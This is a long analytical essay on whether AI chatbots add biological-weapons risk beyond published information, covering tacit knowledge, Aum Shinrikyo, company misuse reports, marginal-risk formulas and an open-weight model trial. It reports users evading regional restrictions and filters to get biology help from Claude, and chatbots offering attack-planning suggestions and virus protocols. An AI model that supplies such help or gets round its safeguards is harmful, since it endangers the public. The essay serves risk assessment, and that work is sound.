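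Dividing users into naive and knowledgeable is useful but coarse, because a project can require several fields and an expert may know only some of them. Sandbrink cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet one hypothesis about the failure is that he misunderstood a basic distinction in bacteriology. In another project, he had the relevant protocols but could not make the procedure work. Sandbrink thinks tailored instructions and troubleshooting help might have made a difference, though he acknowledges that the cult had other problems.

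If he is right, a person who counts as knowledgeable can still fail to understand or adapt once the work leaves their own field. A chatbot would then help least the experts whose training matches the whole task, and they are far fewer than people with biology degrees. The example is still speculative, since nobody can rerun the cult's experiments to see whether a chatbot would have helped.

### Wider access and new capabilities

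Sandbrink, then a researcher at Oxford, also distinguished language models from *biological design tools*, a term he introduced for AI systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models mainly widen access, so that more people could do what a few already can, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling of capability, so that the most capable people could do things nobody can do now.

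The argument from public availability applies only to wider access to knowledge that scientists have already published. It doesn't apply to new designs, which are not in the literature even though the training data may all be public. Someone could still argue that design tools add little risk, perhaps because most designs fail or because using the tools takes expertise, but they would need evidence about the tools.

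The distinction has lasted fairly well. Peppin and colleagues organised their 2024 review around the same two kinds of tool, and their finding of no immediate risk covered design tools as well. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, some participants focused on design tools, which they thought could raise the ceiling for sophisticated actors. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing", as an interviewee puts it in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

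Language models and biological design tools can work together. In 2023, design tools required knowledge of both biology and programming, which kept most beginners out. Sandbrink expected that language models might eventually let people operate these tools in plain language, giving more people access to their more advanced capabilities. Batalis judged that the chatbot "interpreters" available then were not mature enough to guide a beginner through the process. If they mature, a chatbot with only published information could still help its user obtain something new by running the right program and explaining the output.

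### The companies and their testers

Anthropic's case for concern is mostly about what happens after a user has found the information. In its 2025 post, it argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in its potential to act as a "true assistant". A website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, but Anthropic says a sufficiently advanced model might. It says such a model might also process the user's data immediately and share practical know-how that is otherwise hard to find. If so, the information-only assumption is wrong.

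The post says only "may", and its main evidence is a trial in which people with Claude wrote better plans than people with only the internet. The trial tested only what people could write on paper. Anthropic's interests are also mixed. It has a commercial reason to describe its product as a capable assistant, but describing it as a possible weapons risk invites regulation and obliges the company to block questions that paying scientists want answered.

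The opposing position appeared most clearly in April 2026, when several companies had to respond to actual transcripts. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations shared with the newspaper by scientists, some of whom AI companies had enlisted to test their products. The three companies involved, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all said that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, but their replies otherwise differed.

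A Google spokesperson said that the company's biologists had reviewed some chats from an earlier version of its Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Public availability does not establish that information is harmless. One chat ranked threats to livestock farming by the damage they might do. Even if every fact in such a ranking came from a public source, the reader would be spared the work of finding, judging and combining those facts.

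OpenAI made the same argument about a criminal case. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting an attack with a toxin, and a lead investigator told the New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online. That may well be true, and a physician could presumably have found it himself. But AI-powered search makes it harder to measure what a language model adds. When a search engine puts a model's summary above its links, a person with "only the internet" has a language model too, so the baseline already includes some of its help.

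Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that producing plausible-sounding text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. She was claiming that the text was insufficient rather than that it was already public. Insufficiency is harder to verify than public availability, because only an expert can judge whether instructions are sufficient, and experts disagree. One scientist asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

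An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", including questions about how an attacker might plan. Perhaps every element of those answers was already in print somewhere, but that doesn't mean the chatbot added nothing. Relman could have looked them up only after thinking of the questions, and he is far better equipped than most people to think of them.

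His account has limits as evidence. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper to withhold the details, so outsiders cannot check how good the suggestions were. He also did not compare the chatbot with an afternoon of searching. Still, he is an expert reporting that a model helped him know what to look for, the step at which an expert should need the least help.

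The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could carry out the laboratory work but worried about experienced people using AI. Kuhn's and Palacios's views don't fit neatly with the idea that chatbots mainly help novices. A virologist may know nothing about logistics and so be a novice at part of the task.

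In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that models such as Claude had not yet radically changed the level of danger, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He judged their net effect on present biosecurity risk to be relatively limited, but thought this could change as models built specifically for biological research improve. Endy's judgement is compatible with Relman's experience, since a chatbot can be a real help at several steps and still have a small net effect on risk. A small net effect therefore doesn't show that chatbots merely repeat what people could have found.

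National security specialists seem more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 of them. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The question covered both the present and the near future, so a respondent who agreed with Endy about today's chatbots could still have answered yes.

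### Working scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that same month, describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. The users in those five cases were working scientists, not novices, in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. They reached Claude through resellers or by disguising their locations. Several had state support, and one project was due to take place at a military research institute.

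Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research on viruses. A third was about how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and the last two were about toxins and venoms, largely with medical aims. The scientists used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, write software, edit papers and draft funding applications.

The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the company's automated filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that this help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics.

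Anthropic took the cases as evidence that scientists associated with "state actors of concern" were doing significant dual-use research and routinely bypassing its controls to use Claude for that work. It said the cases were not evidence of imminent threats that Claude had made worse. It also concluded that filters alone can't separate beneficial from harmful work at this level, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to users whose legitimacy they have verified.

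Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended, and it does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, in part because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", a remark Engadget also quoted in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The Engadget headline goes further than Anthropic's own claims.

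Anthropic also could not show how much difference Claude made. It could see the conversations but not the laboratory work, and it had no comparison group of scientists doing the same work without Claude. In one case it inferred from later documents that the research had moved beyond a funding proposal, but the scientists might have made the same progress without Claude. The five cases are not typical, because the company chose them as notable. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

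Even so, the cases matter for the argument from public availability. These scientists could already find, understand and judge the relevant papers, and they still went to some trouble to use a model, so better access to the literature can't have been their main reason. They seem to have wanted the model to write drafts, analyse datasets and criticise plans. A published paper can't do those things, so we can learn little about what Claude added for these users from the fact that the information was public.

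It doesn't follow that Claude's help was dangerous. People use tools that save them an afternoon even if the tools don't let them do anything new, and much of this help fits Batalis's description of experts speeding up routine tasks. The help with the grant application went further, since choosing a central hypothesis isn't routine, but a competent virologist could have written the application in a few weeks. The scientists' effort to get around regional restrictions shows that they valued Claude but not what they valued it for, because anyone in their regions who wanted to use it, even for harmless work, had to do the same.

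The absence of novices is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's filters are meant mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so they may have blocked them before a case became notable. There may also have been very few to block. For the scientists Anthropic did describe, the gain from using Claude would depend on who else could help. At a large institute, colleagues and students can draft a proposal or check an analysis, so Claude would partly have replaced their work. A scientist who worked alone, or who wanted to keep a project from colleagues, would have gained more from it.

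## What written information leaves out

Colleagues are useful in a laboratory partly because they know things that nobody has written down. Scientists who publish a method include what they think a trained reader will need. They seldom describe how a healthy sample looks on the second day or what they did when the experiment failed. Other scientists can therefore follow a paper exactly and still fail, even if everything in it is true.

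Many specialists on biological weapons think the lack of this unwritten knowledge has hindered attackers more than any shortage of written information. Their evidence comes mostly from the history of state weapons programmes and one religious cult.

### Why published methods fail in new hands

In 2002, virologists in New York published an experiment that raised fears of terrorists repeating it. According to Kathleen Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), the team had to judge by sight and other senses when a preparation was ready at one stage, and the experiment succeeded only after they had developed a feel for this. Other people with the written protocol and free access to the materials failed because they lacked that feel, which even specialists in the same virus found hard to acquire.

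A protocol can be incomplete even if no one withheld anything. But the New York team learned the skill by practice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge delays newcomers and causes failed attempts without stopping them permanently.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) gives a fuller account of such gaps in weapons work. She had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. In 2014 she published a book with the same main title. Four scholars discuss the book, and she replies to them, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

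In the book she borrows a distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people have to work side by side before anyone notices it. A technician might always tilt a flask in a certain way and never think to mention it until a visitor asks why. Other tacit knowledge is hard to put into words because it is unconscious or too complicated, and people pass it on only through long collaboration.

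In a team, the knowledge is also spread over many people. One of the two H5N1 flu papers that US advisers wanted to redact in 2011 was eight pages long. The work behind it took ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large group, who learned more than eight pages could hold. Vogel describes a 2008 project in which ten researchers, with help from three companies, spent several years building the genome of a small bacterium.

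An organisation can even lose the ability to repeat its own work. In the early 2000s, the US government tried to remake a foam for its Trident missile warheads. The work proved difficult and costs rose because specialists had retired since the Cold War.

Materials and buildings also matter. Vogel points out that equipment that works in a university may not work in a remote outpost. Philip Egert, one of the book's reviewers, thinks a terrorist group could not do the work at all without several years of steady electricity. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that this could be a problem, but recalled that power cuts were common in the Soviet Union too. Even drug companies struggle, though they have money, trained staff and legal access to whatever they need. According to Vogel, successful innovations in biotechnology have typically taken about 35 years to mature.

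### State weapons programmes

American and Soviet weapons scientists had secret reports, large laboratories and one another to draw on as well as the open literature, yet they achieved less than their governments wanted. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures, the US programme cost about $700 million over 27 years and ended with a small arsenal that did not suit the military's needs. The Soviet programme cost some $35 billion over 60 years. It produced several weapons, but during its last two decades it failed to make any from genetically engineered agents, despite a vast expansion.

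She puts much of the blame on organisation. Soviet planners scattered the work over distant sites, political officials interfered in the science, and staff sometimes faked their results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. When either country moved work to a new site or a new team, it met delays and repeated failures.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons, so later programmes had to operate in secret, which made these problems worse. Iraq's leaders chose staff for loyalty rather than competence. In South Africa the scientists had plenty of freedom, which the director used to enrich himself.

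The reviewers mostly admired the book, though they questioned how much the cases prove. Jacques Hymans complained that it never clearly defines success. He pointed to a 1979 leak from a Soviet weapons plant, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. A programme could therefore fall short of military expectations and still be extremely dangerous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with an unfinished agent, and that by success she meant a working weapon that could cause mass casualties. That definition is reasonable for a history of weapons programmes, but it excludes smaller attacks, such as one by a religious cult in Oregon in 1984, which would also matter to someone assessing terrorism.

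The Soviet programme was so badly run that Alexander Montgomery wondered how it had produced anything useful. Its failure with engineered agents is therefore poor evidence that genetic engineering is unsuitable for making new weapons.

More published papers probably would not have rescued any of these programmes. But the programmes are a weaker guide to what a small group would need, because a small group has no rival ministries to coordinate and may settle for something that no army would accept. It also has fewer people to ask when an experiment fails.

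### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-documented case of a small group trying to develop biological weapons. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive known outside a government. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody.

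Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues conducted the interviews for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). At the report's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's chief biologist, a virologist, didn't have that feel. By contrast, Danzig thought someone with the right training could make chemical weapons by following the recipe.

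The cult was also a poor place to do science. Its leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please their guru, Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is unlikely to show sound scientific judgement. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes setbacks in the cult's other weapons projects to fantasy, ideology and capricious leadership. Bleek thinks bungling explains the failure of the biological program about as well as the inherent difficulty of the work does.

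The cult's chemical programme did make a nerve agent, and the cult killed people with it in 1994 and 1995. The biological programme had the same guru and the same atmosphere, so bad organisation alone can't easily explain why only the chemical one succeeded. This suggests that biology was harder for the cult than chemistry, although its chemists may have just been better at their jobs.

Bleek thinks the cult faced several separate problems, so if outside advice had solved one, the next would probably have stopped the work. But the cult kept trying for years. According to Fox News' *Study*, Danzig's team concluded that even a seemingly marginal group can succeed with persistence and luck. If so, a group's lack of skill is less reassuring when it has plenty of time.

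### The inference from rarity

In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), Amesh Adalja writes that when he lectured on how easily someone could make biological weapons, audiences almost always asked why there had been no large attack. He usually had no answer that satisfied him.

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers inferred that since the information is easy to find and attacks are still rare, the main obstacle is probably something else, such as a lack of skill.

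Biological attacks could be rare for many reasons besides a lack of skill. The best evidence that skill is decisive would be many cases of people who wanted to attack, had the information and failed in the lab, but very few such cases are known. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Both cases fit the idea that skill is decisive, but two cases are not much evidence.

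Perhaps few people have wanted to attack with biological weapons. Governments certainly have reasons besides difficulty to hold back. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) puts the difficulty of the work first among its explanations for why states have used these weapons so little, but also considers a taboo against them and the influence of nuclear weapons. Egert argues that a slow and uncertain biological project makes little sense for terrorists, because they can do enormous damage by simpler means, on a date they choose.

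Intent and difficulty are hard to separate, though. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara, after his cult's failures, suspected that the American warnings were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. If people avoid biological weapons because they believe the work is hard, their lack of intent is partly due to the skill barrier, or at least to the belief that it exists.

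Some would-be attackers may have been caught or interrupted. Danzig's team described the Japanese police as "remarkably lax" towards Aum, yet occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. When police stop a group early, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded at the science.

Another possible explanation is that few of those who wanted to attack could use the literature, since few people have both a murderous grievance and a doctorate in the right field. This explanation weakens the inference most, because it would make information part of the obstacle after all.

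Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) makes it possible to compare some of these explanations by estimating separately how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, and how many would be caught or stopped. It covers only individuals and very small groups who want to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could make such a virus without new AI help, with a plausible range of 23,000 to 405,000. He assumes that very few would try, about three in ten million each year even among biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. He puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused in this way at 0.15 per cent.

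On these figures, such attacks are rare mainly because very few of the people able to carry one out want to. A long period without such an epidemic is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual risk is 0.15 per cent, the chance of fifty years without one is about 93 per cent. Righetti estimates that future AI systems able to coach people in laboratory work and in planning an attack could raise the annual risk to about 1 per cent. Even then, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 60 per cent.

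Righetti's inputs are judgements, which nobody can check against a series of past epidemics. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave similar middle estimates, but their ranges were also wide. His model therefore can't establish that attacks are rare because few people intend them. It does show that attacks could be rare even if skill were not especially scarce, so we can't infer from their rarity alone how much information matters. Failed attempts like Aum's are better evidence, though there have fortunately been few.

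### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to building biological weapons. They think much of the know-how needed to build one can be put into words, and that language models can supply it.

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge useful to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. Once somebody articulates it, it is no longer tacit. They therefore break the supposed barrier of tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give useful guidance on each. They call the things a project has to get right "elements of success".

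Brent and McKelvey then cite as a precedent a Norwegian extremist with no real scientific training who built a bomb in 2011 using information he had found online. They claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in handling animal viruses. They also review past efforts to write down virology procedures in detail. They tried three models from 2024, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon, and call for benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that cover all the elements of success.

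The precedent shows that a determined novice can teach himself difficult technical work, which counts against treating tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier. But according to the blog post, he had to go beyond written instructions, repeatedly solving unexpected problems and choosing between alternatives. He seems to have needed practical skill and acquired it on his own. He is also a single case, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded.

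The bomber, like Aum, succeeded in chemistry. Bleek notes that his manifesto also recommended biological weapons, though no evidence emerged that he had obtained any. Brent and McKelvey may be right that his chemistry was more complex than much laboratory biology, but the usual objection is that biology is less predictable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so the same steps may not give the same result twice.

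The replies to the paper have mostly been indirect. The blog post raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". Dialogues with a chatbot can't answer this, because nobody has to make the advice work in practice. An experiment with novices in a real laboratory, like the one researchers reported in 2026, tests this more directly.

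Another difficulty, which *Bio hazards* attributes to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, is that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The same article reports that in Anthropic's tests, experts using the company's models wrote better virology protocols than experts with only the internet, yet every protocol contained a mistake serious enough to make the experiment fail. If experts missed those mistakes, beginners would probably miss them too. But a failed experiment shows that something was wrong, so bad advice may only delay a persistent user. Newer models may also make fewer such mistakes than the ones Brent and McKelvey tried.

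### Why test for knowledge at all?

Although skill matters so much, AI researchers also test what models know. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They claimed only that the test was a proxy for hazardous knowledge, not that it measured whether somebody could build a weapon. They wanted a public test because most existing ones were private, and they also wanted to check whether "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a trained model, had worked.

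Both purposes make sense even if information is not the main obstacle. A model that doesn't know the basics of a field is unlikely to be good at troubleshooting in it. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model, but they can't control who owns a laboratory. The test is less useful as a measure of danger. A low score is mildly reassuring, at least if the model can't look up the answers, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could help a beginner with an experiment that has gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey want broader benchmarks partly to address this limitation.

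### When a model supplies the missing part

Tacit knowledge could increase the risk that AI adds, although people usually cite it as a reason for calm, as staff of the US biotechnology commission did in their 2024 briefing. The more that published papers leave out, the less an attacker can do without AI, and the more a model would add if it could fill the gap. The model would then be supplying information that the public record lacks, so the availability of published papers would not show that its contribution was small.

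A chatbot's written answers can't help much with skills that are hard to put into words. But where knowledge is missing only because nobody wrote it down, a model might work out what usually goes wrong at a certain stage from thousands of partly relevant methods and complaints. Many models also accept photographs, so a beginner doesn't always have to know which detail to describe.

Righetti uses the name "AI Lab Coach" for a system that could teach specialised laboratory skills and troubleshoot experiments, which future models may be able to do. A system would meet his threshold if, in a controlled trial, it enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. Scoring highly on a knowledge test or fluently explaining a published paper would not count.

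A coach of this kind could not provide a building, reliable power or hands-on skill, and its user would still have to wait for each experiment to run before learning whether the advice was any good. But it might help the user work out sooner what to try next after a failure. That would matter most to a group like Aum, which was willing to keep trying but often didn't know what it was doing wrong.

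## How to calculate the added risk

Even a model that coached beginners through failed experiments might add a lot of risk or very little, depending on what the beginners could do without it and what else stood in their way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a method for assessing this. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but most of the method works for any model. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations (Stanford CRFM project page, 2024), including Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models and so have an interest in the answer.

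### Six steps

The framework borrows from computer security, where analysts describe a threat in detail before they decide what to do about it. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
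5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In the biosecurity study, Gopal and colleagues (2023) warned that people without training could obtain and create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They identified the threat clearly and covered some existing defences, but not controls on buying materials. They did not analyse how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model, compare the model with the internet, or give evidence that the safeguards on closed models would withstand users who tried to get round them. They proposed legal liability and insurance as defences, but did not show that these would work.

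Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk, but they did not say the study was wrong. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study cannot show by itself that the increase is small.

As an example of a model that merely duplicates an existing risk, Kapoor and colleagues give one that provides biological information already on Wikipedia. That is fair under the usability assumption that the user would have found and understood the article. They were more careful about fake sexual images of real people. Such images could already be made with Photoshop, but Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable because open models had made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and there had been real victims.

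Ten months later, Peppin and colleagues still described research on AI and biological risk as "nascent" and "often speculative". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also has no method for combining the answers into a number.

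### A formula and an invented example

One simple way to get a number is to divide potential attackers into groups and multiply three things for each group:

*risk from a group = attempts × chance of success × harm from a success*

The total risk is the sum of the risks from each group. An analyst calculates this total for a world with the model and for a world without it, and the difference is the marginal risk.

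The groups need separate calculations because a model may help amateurs a great deal and experts hardly at all. Righetti used a longer version of this formula to estimate epidemic risk, with three groups: about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one group makes two attempts a year, and each success would kill 50,000 people. To succeed, the group needs the right information, practical skill and everything else, such as materials, money and luck in avoiding the police. The chance of success is the product of the chances of having each of these three.

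| | Information | Skill | Everything else | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 160 |
| Model improves information | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0019 | 190 |
| Model improves information and skill | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.00285 | 285 |

Expected deaths are an average over a very large number of years. In nearly all of those years nobody would die, and in a few of them 50,000 people would.

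Better information raises the chance of success by 19 per cent, so the marginal risk is 30 expected deaths a year. Even perfect information would raise the chance by only 25 per cent, because these attackers already had a 0.8 chance of getting the information they needed. The argument from public availability is right about attackers like these, because a model that supplies only information can't add much to the risk in percentage terms when information is already plentiful.

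If the model also raises skill from 0.02 to 0.03, the chance of success is 78 per cent higher than without the model, and the marginal risk is 125 expected deaths a year. The one-point rise in skill increased the chance of success more than the fifteen-point rise in information did, because skill was so scarce to begin with.

Suppose the group had started with 0.2 for information instead of 0.8, perhaps because its members couldn't make sense of the papers. Improving information to 0.95 would then multiply the chance of success by 4.75, from 0.0004 to 0.0019. The attackers would end up as dangerous as in the second row of the table, but the model would be responsible for far more of the danger. The added risk therefore depends heavily on whether the starting figure is 0.8 or 0.2, and we can't determine which is right just from knowing that the papers are online.

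The formula also includes the risk from people who try only because they think a chatbot will help. If the group in the first row made three attempts a year instead of two, expected deaths would rise from 160 to 240, even with no change in the chance of success. Righetti makes a similar adjustment in his scenario with an AI coach, where he doubles the share of people who would try in the two groups without biology doctorates and leaves it unchanged for the biologists.

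### The independence assumption

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that they are independent, meaning that people with the right information are no more likely than anyone else to have the skill. This is doubtful in biology, because the same training usually provides both.

If 800 of 1,000 attackers have the information, 20 have the skill, and the two are independent, then 16 people have both. If the model raises the share with the information to 0.95, 19 people have both, an increase of 19 per cent, as in the table. But if all 20 skilled people learned the information during their training, then 20 people have both before and after the model arrives. In that case, 150 more people get the information from the model, but none of them can do the work, so the marginal risk is zero.

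The error can also run the other way. Perhaps the 20 skilled people are technicians from another field who are all among the 200 without the information, so nobody has both the skill and the information at first. If the model informs 150 of those 200 at random, about 15 people will have both, and the risk rises from zero.

The added risk depends partly on what share of the people who learn something new from the model have the skill to use it. Surveys of what the average person can find online don't measure this share.

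### Choosing a baseline

The added risk depends on what "without the model" means. The baseline could be the internet before chatbots, today's internet with AI summaries above the search results, or a world in which everyone already has the best open-weight model. If a new model gives a user a 0.0020 chance of success, to use another invented number, the added risk is 0.0020 minus the user's chance of success under the chosen baseline.

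| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet before chatbots | 0.0010 | 100 per cent |
| Search with AI summaries | 0.0014 | 43 per cent |
| Best open-weight model | 0.0019 | 5 per cent |

All three percentages are correct. The first measures how much AI has changed the overall risk, which a government might want to know. The second applies to somebody who would otherwise use an ordinary search engine, and the third to somebody who would otherwise download a rival model. Trials have mostly used the internet as the baseline, while some developers compare their models with other models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, begins by identifying comparable models as a reference class.

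The open-weight baseline has risen quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran in August 2025 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well.

It makes sense to treat open-weight models differently from closed ones when choosing a baseline, because a company can withdraw a closed model from its servers within hours, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model. A closed model is therefore a less permanent part of the baseline. Its safeguards also matter, because a model that refuses dangerous questions helps an attacker less than its test scores suggest, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards work.

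### The Beam trial

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

Part of the evidence came from a trial of 20 people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

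The Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about 1.1.

Reflection says that the difference is not statistically significant and that the trial covers only one virus, but it still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this because it had no group without a model, so there is no baseline to subtract. The many zeros suggest that five hours with a chatbot isn't enough for most novices. But one novice did much better, and we don't know what that person would have written with a search engine. Averages and medians are also a poor guide, since the risk comes from the few people who do well.

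The comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret. Beam's users may have scored lower because it refused to help them, not because it knew less. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, whereas ten of the other twelve models refused 36 per cent or fewer. Beam also came first among the 13 models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. It scored 61 per cent, and a score of 31 per cent is higher than the median expert's.

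Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to refuse less. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same point about DeepSeek-R1, an earlier open-weight model, and concludes that a comparison made at release can't show how much harm the model will eventually do.

Reflection's rating may still be correct, because Kimi K3 is already on other people's computers and withholding Beam would not have removed it. But "Limited" describes how Beam differs from its rivals, so the rating would be the same whether the whole group was harmless or dangerous. All 13 models beat the expert score on the pathogen test. Reflection also cites the "wide existing availability of comparable capability" as a reason for the rating, which is the argument from public availability applied to other companies' models instead of published papers.

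### Baseline drift

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a large rise in risk if each model is slightly better than the last. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together the ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), without anyone approving a large increase. If each new model only matches the existing ones, the comparison does no harm, because the baseline stays the same.

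*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls releasing open-weight models based on comparisons with earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a "boiling frog", which supposedly fails to notice that its water is slowly warming.

Small increases are also very hard to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed at some task with the old model and 5.5 per cent with the new one, a relative rise of 10 per cent. An experiment would need roughly 30,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical rules. Reflection had ten in each group. A developer could therefore run an honest trial and find no difference even though the new model had raised the baseline.

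Comparing every model with a fixed baseline as well, such as the internet of 2022, would reveal the accumulated rise in risk. But if ten developers each add to the risk in turn, this seems hard on the tenth, who would have to answer for all ten increases even though holding back its own model would prevent only the last. Another remedy is to set a limit on the total risk and decide in advance what happens when the models reach it. Either way, somebody has to be responsible for the total, and a single developer has little reason to take on that responsibility.

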